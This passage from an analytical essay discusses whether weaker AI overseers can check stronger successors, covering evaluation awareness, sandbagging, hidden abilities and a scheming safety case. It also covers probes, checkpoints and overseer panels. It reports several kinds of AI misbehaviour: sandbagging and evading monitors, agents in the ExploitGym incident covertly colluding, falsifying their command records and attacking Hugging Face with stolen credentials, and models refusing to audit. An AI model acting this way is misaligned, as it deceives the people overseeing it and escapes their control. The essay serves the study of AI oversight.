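A successor that underperforms only in tests has to distinguish them from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. When Li and colleagues gave models a random test record and a random record of real use, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest of the 12 models did so 76 percent of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, so a successor will probably be better at recognising tests than its overseer.

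The researchers asked the models directly, so these results measure ability, and a model may never consider the question unprompted. Writing style may also explain part of the result. Among records of real use, the model that wrote the record accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the record seemed, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's records the most realistic.

Direct evidence shows that recognising a test can change what a model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. An overseer that sees its successor behave well in tests may therefore overestimate how well the successor will behave afterwards.

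Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because it recognised one. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also finds that the effect on behaviour depends on how a model thinks about the test, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) draws a similar distinction from experiments on 37 open models. An overseer therefore can't correct its successor's good results by a fixed amount.

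Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and an overseer can at least see those remarks. But Li and colleagues cite a finding that models that don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, though with no clear sign that they are unaware of it.

### What an overseer cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a more general reason why an overseer might miss a gap. In its theory, inputs that an agent, human or AI, can't tell apart form a group, and all of the agent's groups together make up its *partition*. One partition *refines* another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other. An agent whose partition refines its overseer's sees every difference that the overseer sees, and perhaps more.

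In a smaller version of one of Mahran's examples, a mathematics problem has four worked solutions. The reasoning in each is either sound or flawed, and the final answer is either 3 or 8. The overseer reads only the final answer. It shows the successor one solution at a time, and the successor passes if it returns a solution that looks the same to the overseer.

| What the successor reads | Solutions it cannot tell apart | Can it pass on all four? |
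|---|---|---|
| Answer and reasoning | none | yes |
| Answer only | sound 3 and flawed 3; sound 8 and flawed 8 | yes |
| Reasoning only | sound 3 and sound 8; flawed 3 and flawed 8 | no |
| Neither | all four | no |

A successor that reads both the reasoning and the answer can hide that it reads the reasoning. Whenever it receives a solution with the answer 3, it can return the sound solution with that answer, and it can do the same for 8. A successor that reads only the answer can do this too, so the overseer gets identical replies from both and cannot tell which one noticed the flawed reasoning.

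A successor that reads only the reasoning can't hide its weakness. It can't tell the sound solutions with answers 3 and 8 apart, so it gives the same reply to both. That reply can't match both answers, so the overseer sees the successor fail at least once.

Mahran proves both results in general:

- If the successor's partition refines the overseer's, the successor can behave exactly like an agent that sees only what the overseer sees. Each of the successor's groups lies inside one of the overseer's, so the successor always knows what the overseer would see and can ignore the rest.
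- If two inputs look the same to the successor, and no single reply is acceptable for both, the successor must fail on at least one of them. The overseer will find this out if it tries both.

Random guessing helps a weak successor only slightly. If it answers 3 with probability q and 8 otherwise, it passes on both inputs with probability q(1 − q), which is at most ¼. Its chance of passing five independent rounds is at most 1 in 1,024.

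A pass therefore shows that the successor can detect at least as much as its overseer, but not how much more. Asking harder questions doesn't change this if the overseer's ability to grade the answers stays the same. An overseer that is far too weak for its job also gets no warning, because a pass looks the same to it as it would to an adequate overseer.

The test is even worse at detecting sandbagging. An overseer that treated every failure as suspicious would accuse the successors that really couldn't read the answer and clear the one that was hiding its ability to read the reasoning. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. In a chain of overseers, that assumption is close to circular, because the tests are partly meant to find out whether the successor cooperates.

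### When each sees something the other misses

The successor that reads only the reasoning is the most relevant to uneven abilities. Its partition doesn't refine the overseer's, and the overseer's doesn't refine its own, because each sees a difference that the other misses. Mahran expects this to be typical of agents built in different ways. (Models from one family may be closer to the orderly case.)

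The overseer sees this successor fail and may conclude that the successor is weaker, although the failure concerns only the final answer. A system that reads neither the answer nor the reasoning could give the same replies, so the overseer can't tell from them that the successor has an ability the overseer lacks.

An overseer that can't recognise any performance above its own level can mistake a stronger successor for a weaker one. In an earlier example, the overseer scored 60 at each of coding, cryptography and concealment, while its successor scored 66, 54 and 69. With this limitation, the overseer would record the successor's scores as 60, 54 and 60, an average of 58. It would believe that the successor is 2 points behind, when it is 3 points ahead, because it would count the successor's weakness in cryptography but miss its leads in coding and concealment. This wouldn't happen where a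 program can check the answers, but few overseers will have such a program for concealment.

The theory measures whether a system can tell inputs apart, but not whether it has the skill to use the difference. A beginner at chess can see that two positions differ without knowing the right move in either. Mahran acknowledges that any system able to copy its input passes the test in the example, whatever else it can do. Language models can copy their prompts, so by this definition they already distinguish almost everything. The result that exposes weak successors therefore rarely applies to them, and their wrong answers come from a lack of skill.

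The result about hiding is limited too, because it shows only that the right replies exist. To give them, a successor would have to know how its overseer sees things and be able to work the replies out. Mahran also assumes that each reply depends only on what the agent perceives in the current input, so the theory doesn't cover a system that remembers earlier questions. Nor does it weigh differences by importance, so a hidden difference could be trivial or disastrous. The theory shows that large gaps can go unnoticed but doesn't estimate how often they will.

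### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to argue from tests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2025 it published a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

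1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of the setting in which it runs.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both are true, nobody has to show that the model has good goals. This would be very useful to an overseer, because a successor's goals are harder to check than its abilities.

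*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six people, each working about one day a week. The reviewers praised the safety case's clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but found important gaps.

Google DeepMind based the second premise on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same basic form, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so they counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the premise. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. Stealth seems to be uneven, since a model can be poor at hiding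 what it has done but fairly good at steering a decision.

The reviewers found moderate support in the results for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. Google DeepMind had mostly tested the model without the tools, memory and access to company information that a deployed system may have. It had also acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging, but had not ruled this out. A model that understood its situation well enough to hide that understanding would fail the awareness tests and so appear safe.

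Uneven abilities matter most for the first premise. Google DeepMind itself had noted that a model might fall short on stealth yet have some other superhuman skill, such as coding or hacking, that let it cause harm without alerting anyone, and the reviewers recorded this as an unresolved objection. If the people checking a piece of code can't understand it, its author doesn't need to be good at hiding what it does. The safety case set its threshold for stealth by comparison with human employees, who rarely write code their colleagues can't understand. A system with a different mix of abilities may need much less stealth than a human saboteur would, so the conclusion could be false even if every test of stealth were accurate.

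Barrett and colleagues also argued that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 an erroneous program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is strong because ordinary controls let through one change that caused billions of dollars in damage. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers used for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that someone could easily cause such harm on purpose, but they weaken the assumption that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the best saboteurs.

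The reviewers held the document to the standards of a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. It deserves a more generous reading as research.

Google's policy has become more definite since September 2025, when the company still called its levels for misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally, and adds safeguards if necessary. A model with superhuman coding skill but little stealth might stay below that level. Google has separate thresholds for hacking and AI research,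 but the hacking threshold concerns people who misuse a model.

### Looking beyond the successor's answers

Mahran's result about hiding applies to overseers that see only a successor's behaviour. An overseer that can read the successor's internal activations may do better, although a probe gives stronger evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the successor must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, it might still distinguish the inputs in a way that the probe misses.

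In the auditing game, deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks and were much more effective than reading transcripts. They also raised false alarms about honest models, and the investigators had trouble deciding which readings to trust. This approach needs a probe that captures the relevant difference, reliable examples for calibrating it, and a successor that can't shape its own activations to fool the probe.

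Training the successor was the most effective method in the game. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. Training them on other tasks didn't work. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an overseer mostly needs to know how capable its successor is, not whether the low score was deliberate.

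The drawback of fine-tuning is that someone has to provide the demonstration. The investigators got theirs from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. An overseer at the top of a chain has no stronger model that it can trust, and it can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for hidden abilities that the overseer shares than for those in which the successor is ahead. For mathematics and code, training on automatically checked answers might replace demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

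Adding random noise to a model's internal numbers can reveal sandbagging without a demonstration. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues in which noise made honest models perform worse but many sandbagging models perform better, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill. When a prompt instructed the model to sandbag, noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. The method works only if noise disrupts the hiding more easily than the ability, which may not be true of difficult tasks, and if the overseer can recognise better answers.

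An overseer can also forecast its successor's abilities from those of earlier models. Google sets alert thresholds below its danger levels and aims to get a warning before a model could reach a danger level between two full assessments. A successor that scores far below the forecast on one dangerous skill may be sandbagging and deserves a closer look. Forecasting assumes that the skill grows fairly smoothly, that someone has been tracking it, and that the earlier models didn't hide it.

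Suppose a developer sets the alert four months of normal progress below the danger level. A model just under the alert gets approval, and its successor arrives four months later. If the successor is seven months ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was at exploiting software flaws, it has made eleven months of progress and is well past the danger level. Google would test again before releasing the successor to the public, but would then be relying on the tests rather than the forecast.

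Finally, an overseer can compare several sources of information, such as the successor's answers, its written reasoning, a probe and a system log. Mahran proves that a successor that controls one source can use it to hide only differences that none of the other sources reveal. The proof assumes that the overseer checks the sources against each other and that the successor can't influence the others. Asking the successor to explain itself adds little, because the successor also controls the explanation. Mahran cites an experiment in which models sandbagged on instruction while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2 to 6 percent of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 percent when they did.

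Another source of information may still leave the successor's motives unclear. In the example with four solutions, a second observer who reads the reasoning would notice if the successor returned a sound solution in place of a flawed one. Together, the two observers would know that the successor had failed to match the reasoning, but not whether it had seen the flaw.

Independent sources are particularly hard to secure in a chain, because AI systems may write the software that oversees later ones. Barrett and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could weaken Google's monitoring or testing code during ordinary work, months before a more capable successor exploited the weakness. Comparing sources would then require at least one log or monitor that no earlier system in the chain could have altered.

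## Ways to narrow the gap on a single ability

When a successor is far ahead of its overseer on one ability, the developer can try to preserve the chain of oversight by putting an intermediate model between the two, running more copies of the overseer, training a specialist for that ability, or bringing in other kinds of overseers. The developer can also try to build a successor that never acquires the dangerous ability.

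### Letting earlier versions check later ones

As Adrià argued to Hubinger, an overseer can instil good values in its successor while the successor is still weaker. Towards the end of training, when the successor becomes more capable than the overseer, the developer can instead have it checked by a *checkpoint*, a version of the successor saved slightly earlier in the same run. This supports the small-step premise, since developers can save as many checkpoints as they like.

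Checkpoints can also make the gaps more even. Take the earlier example of an overseer and a successor scored on three abilities, and suppose each of the successor's abilities rises in a straight line from zero during training, and the developer saves a checkpoint 95 percent of the way through:

| | Coding | Cryptography | Concealment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original overseer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
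| Checkpoint | 63 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Finished successor | 66 | 54 | 69 | 63 |

The original overseer and the checkpoint have the same average, but the original trails the successor by 9 points on concealment, while the checkpoint trails by 3 on every ability. The developer should still keep the original overseer for cryptography, where it is ahead of both. The switch to a checkpoint should come at 87 percent of the run, when the successor passes the original overseer on concealment, even though the original stays ahead on average until 95 percent.

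In practice, abilities don't improve together like this. Developers usually train a model on text first and on automatically checked tasks later, so a checkpoint from before the later stage may lack the skills in which the successor is stronger. If an ability appears abruptly, the last checkpoint without it must oversee one that has it in full. Each extra handover can also fail, so too many steps can make a chain less safe.

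The checkpoint may also be untrustworthy, because it is an earlier version of the successor and has any bad goals the model had already picked up when the developer saved it. Adrià expected early values to last, but Hubinger doubted it. He expected developers to train models very hard on objectives that reward gaining resources and power, and a model has to pursue both to score well on those objectives, whatever values it started with.

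Hubinger worries most about sabotaged safety research. A misaligned model wouldn't need to take over anything itself if it could align its successor to its own goals. Reversing the sign of a few experimental results might be enough, and doing that takes so little reasoning that a monitor would have little to detect. Adrià replied that the previous model would have plenty of time to examine the suspect one. Another commenter pointed out that if researchers cross-check results carefully, a saboteur has to reason much more to avoid getting caught.

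If the checkpoint does catch the successor scheming, the developer could train the successor until the alarm stops, but this may only teach it to scheme without setting off the alarm. Some researchers would rather throw the successor away and try a different training method, using the alarm only to reject failures. If one method in ten produces an honest successor, and the alarm catches 90 percent of schemers and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest models, then about 51 percent of the successors that pass are honest. That is much better than 10 percent, but still too risky for a system that will oversee the next one, because the other 49 percent are all schemers that the alarm can't detect.

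### Who sets the size of the steps

Small steps also depend on companies being willing to take them, and outsiders can't easily see how large the steps are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some would stop training new ones.

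These accounts are anonymous and include no measurements of any gap, but they are a reason not to estimate the size of the steps from public releases. A regulator or outside researcher who tests the newest public model may be studying a model a generation or more behind the one helping to build the next.

Unreleased models can be useful links in a chain of overseers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release, although it was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so it is roughly the kind of intermediate model a careful developer would want. Anthropic was also using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If some of that data goes into training, an internal model can shape its successor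 without having passed the checks that come with a public release.

Each company decides for itself when a jump in capability is too large. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as people followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both decisions may have been right, but slowing a release doesn't shrink the gap between two internal models, which is the gap that matters for a chain of overseers.

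An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, which at least shows that a developer can slow down at the right stage. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees of both companies told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

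### More labour from the same overseer

Some defenders of the chain expect oversight to get easier in one respect, because each new model can supply more labour for checking the next. This would support the tolerance premise, since ten thousand copies of an overseer, given months to look, might cope with a gap that a single copy could not. Ryan Greenblatt makes a version of this argument in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* He expects safety work to gain more from extra labour, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work does. If so, keeping each system safe should take a shrinking share of the total effort as AI labour becomes abundant.

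A rough calculation shows how much this might have to achieve. Both sides of the debate have discussed a company that spends 5 percent of its resources on safety and 95 percent on capabilities. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, safety progress grows with labour to the power 0.7 and capabilities progress with labour to the power 0.3. Labour would have to grow by a factor of

19^(1/(0.7 − 0.3)) ≈ 1,600

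to make up for the 19-to-1 difference in resources. Critics make a similar point when they say that the difference in bottlenecks would have to be worth several orders of magnitude. The exponents are invented, though, and safety research may not need to match capabilities research at all. It only has to be good enough at each step.

The best evidence on what abundant AI labour can do for oversight comes from the investigation of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. About 700 of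 the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three people, including Greenblatt, spent at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behavior. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, one person reading full-time would need about 160 years to read them all. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, AI agents could in principle do it in about 16 minutes. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents often managed layers of other agents.

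The agents' judgment was much less impressive than their speed. One left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had faked the record of their own commands found 96 cases but missed several others, including the agent that had started the message board.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second Sol agent review the episode, and that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

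So the second copy made the first copy's mistake slightly worse instead of correcting it. More copies help when the overseer has too much to read, but not when every copy is too charitable in the same way. The people in charge couldn't easily compensate, because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often hard to understand. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and that better prompts helped somewhat.

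The arrangement was fairly close to one step in a chain of AI overseers, with Sol, a released model, examining the behaviour of an unreleased one. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which may not have been more capable than Sol overall. The other 5 percent were copies of Sol, so the investigators couldn't rule out that their Sol analysts had lied to them, although they didn't notice any specific case.

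The incident also shows that the AIs being overseen can get more labour, just as an overseer can. One agent on the message board coordinated hundreds of others, and more than 15 percent of its assignments were about falsifying transcripts. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Equally capable agents working alone probably couldn't have got as far. If successors can pool their efforts like this, the labour available for evading oversight also grows with capability.

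*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR had published in 2025, in which people had labelled cases of misbehaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats to get a better score, but only about 80 percent of sandbagging. Some of the auditors, such as GPT-6 Astra, came out about a year after METR labelled the transcripts, so even a newer model may miss some of an older model's misbehaviour.

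If 1,000 out of a million transcripts contained sandbagging, auditors at these rates would find 800 of them and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 63 would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. A chain of overseers needs to catch nearly every case if one undetected schemer is enough to corrupt it. Overseers also have to be willing to audit, and two of the newest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do it at all, though different prompts might have changed that.

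### An overseer trained on one model

Another way to close a gap on one ability is to train an overseer specifically for it. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce for an AI system that specialises in a single other model, the *subject model*. In a chain of overseers, the subject model would be the successor. The specialist could be mediocre at cryptography and most other things as long as it was very good at predicting the successor's behaviour. The premise that the overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor would then hold for the ability that oversight most depends on.

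Steinhardt starts from the idea that most questions about a model can become computer programs that experiment on it. To look for sandbagging, a program could:

1. take a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and have a model write 20 tasks that fit it;
2. give the subject each task twice, once with a label saying that it's a safety test and once without;
3. have another model rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10;
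4. report whether the unlabelled replies scored at least about 1.5 points higher on average.

Transluce would generate a huge variety of such programs, run them, and train the specialist to predict some of the outputs from the others. Asking where the subject sandbags then means asking for a kind of task, *given* that the difference in scores is above 1.5. In the language of probability, the specialist samples from

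P(kind of task | difference > 1.5).

Later stages would train it to reason its way to rare cases and to turn questions in ordinary language into programs.

The program's output is correct by definition, so nobody has to judge whether a training example is correct. A weak overseer can therefore produce unlimited good training data about a stronger model. People can also check any of the specialist's answers by rerunning the program behind it. This is an advantage over METR's situation, where checking an AI agent's summary could mean reading a transcript of several million tokens.

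But people can misinterpret a correct output. If the subject recognises both versions of a task as tests, it may sandbag on both, and the program will report no difference. The program also relies on another model's ratings, so a weak rater could miss a subtle drop in quality.

Searching for rare results also produces false positives. Suppose the ratings vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 2 points, for reasons unrelated to the label. The difference between two averages of 20 ratings then has a standard deviation of √(4/20 + 4/20), or about 0.63, and will exceed 1.5 by chance nearly 1 percent of the time. If the specialist tested 1,000 kinds of task on which the subject never sandbags, about nine would look like sandbagging. This is easy to fix, because retesting those nine with fresh tasks would expose most of them as false positives.

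Under the July 2026 plan, Transluce intends to build the system in stages to learn early whether the approach works. Even if it does, what the specialist learns about one model may not hold for the next. Each overseer in the chain would need new experiments on its own successor, and some successors may be dangerous to experiment on. A specialist trained on successive models from the same family might need much less new data, but researchers would have to test that.

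### Panels of different overseers

If no single overseer is good at everything, a developer can use a panel of overseers with different strengths. On each ability, the panel is potentially as good as its best member, so it might not be far behind the successor on any ability, even if every member is far behind on at least one. A panel also helps with the visibility premise, because disagreement between members is a sign that at least one of them has missed something.

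How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose each overseer misses 20 percent of flaws. Their misses could be independent, or half of each overseer's misses could come from a blind spot they all share.

| Number of overseers | Flaws that all miss, independent mistakes | Flaws that all miss, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
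| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the members of a panel share a blind spot that covers 10 percent of flaws, the panel will miss at least that 10 percent, however many members it has. Adding members also raises the rate of false alarms. If three overseers each independently flag 5 percent of innocent work, the panel flags about 14 percent of it.

Unfortunately, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the paper introduces a measure of how much more their mistakes overlap than chance would predict. Since the paper dates from February 2025, it doesn't cover the current generation, but if the trend has continued, a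 panel of leading models gives less protection now than it used to.

The paper also finds that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. An overseer from the successor's own family may share its strengths, and so have the more even gap suggested earlier, but still be too generous to it. Sol's charitable summaries of the Hugging Face agents fit this pattern, though they may have had another cause. A developer could get some of the advantages of each by combining an overseer from the family with one or two from outside it.

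Using different models on a panel isn't enough either. The Hugging Face agents came from at least two models, and they readily worked together without being asked. One OpenAI researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain this. Overseers from separate companies with different training might be less inclined to side with the system they are checking, but each company would have to give a competitor's model access to its most sensitive systems.

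### Handing over to a system with the right weaknesses

Greenblatt's proposal in Redwood Research's essay is partly about choosing which abilities the successor has, whereas the remedies so far work with whatever abilities it has. He calls the final handover *deference*, in which people let AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. He thinks deference is safest with systems only slightly above the minimum capability that the work requires.

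His main reason is that less capable systems are less likely to scheme. They are also easier to oversee on any given task and easier to contain beforehand, and they would do less damage if someone stole them. Weaker systems might work more slowly, but Greenblatt still expects those that are only as clever as top human experts to run more than 30 times faster than people. If people need several months to prepare a safe handover, those months are the bottleneck, and it makes little difference whether the AI systems then work 20 or 500 times faster than people.

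Developers could lower the minimum level by improving the abilities that would otherwise hold safety work back. Greenblatt lists skill at messy conceptual research, judgment where feedback is poor, and foresight about safety problems. If developers improved these early, they wouldn't have to wait for a system that is also much better at reasoning silently, an ability that makes undetected scheming more likely. He suggests training on problems that need similar judgment but have checkable answers, such as forecasting, and collecting human data in the relevant fields even at great expense. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, so the mix of abilities that AIs have by default could be much worse than the best possible one.

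To check whether a system has the right profile, developers could test whether it can reproduce or improve on unpublished safety research. They could also run a long trial. For systems that would work for five months after the handover, the trial might last one month, which at 50 times human speed would produce about four years' worth of work. Reviewing that work might take people years, which Greenblatt considers the main difficulty. He assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, since a schemer would do well on the tests.

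This approach aims for a successor that is better than its overseer at research but worse at deception. The gaps would still be uneven, contrary to the premise, but in a harmless direction.

### Whether useful and dangerous abilities come apart

The benchmark studies give some reason for doubt. If a single general factor explains 75 percent of the variance in every ability, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.75. A system two standard deviations above average at safety research would then, on average, be 1.5 standard deviations above average at deception. Only about 1 percent of systems that good at research would be below average at deception. These figures describe models that nobody trained to be good at safety research and bad at deception, so a deliberate effort might do better. In current models, the ability to detect deception and the ability to deceive do seem to be partly separate,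 as Grok's results in *Carrot-Parsnip* suggest.

A harder problem is that the useful work may need dangerous skills. In Redwood Research's essay, the AI systems are expected to gain time for safety work, for instance by advocating policies to governments or sabotaging foreign adversaries. A system that can do these things is good at persuasion and covert action. Even ordinary safety research includes working out how a model might get past its monitors, so a system that does this research learns how to get past them. Developers could leave the political work to people, and Greenblatt allows for a period in which people keep some tasks, but he thinks human labour would soon become too slow.

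Greenblatt also worries that deference may require a system that learns from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Given far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, such a system could quickly become superhuman at almost everything, including the abilities that developers had tried to hold back. He guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes the whole proposal less attractive.

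Some critics think there is no safe level. One, replying to Greenblatt, is about 70 percent confident that any amount of cognitive power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to outwit and defeat humanity. On this view, it makes little difference whether the power comes from one brilliant system or from a hundred thousand weaker ones working for the equivalent of 20 years. Partial alignment would also make little difference, because a system whose goals differ even somewhat from people's would still gain by seizing power.

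This argument treats cognitive power as one quantity, which critics who point to uneven abilities reject. But if they think a successor can be slightly stronger overall and vastly stronger at deception, they should accept that one could also be strong at research and fairly weak at deception, which is Greenblatt's profile. Only this second kind of successor is useful, and nobody has shown how to produce it reliably. Uneven abilities also make it hard for developers to know whether they have it.

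Another critic objects to having AI systems solve alignment at all, because AI companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, apparently expect to be unable to solve it themselves, and plan to rely on a technique nobody has ever used. The critic compares this to a space agency that builds its rockets out of wood and takes comfort in having switched from maple to oak. A company might reasonably answer that its rivals' plans are even worse, but the critic says it should then tell the public that its own plan is frighteningly risky and call for a halt.

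This objection affects how much evidence a developer should want before relying on any particular remedy, though it doesn't show that the remedy fails. Greenblatt agrees with much of it. He says that deferring to AI systems in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be far better. Once the systems are in place and well enough aligned, he thinks they have perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers. But he would hand over only when his best guess was that this beat the alternatives, and he notes that a developer running out of time might reach that point while the handover was still extremely risky.
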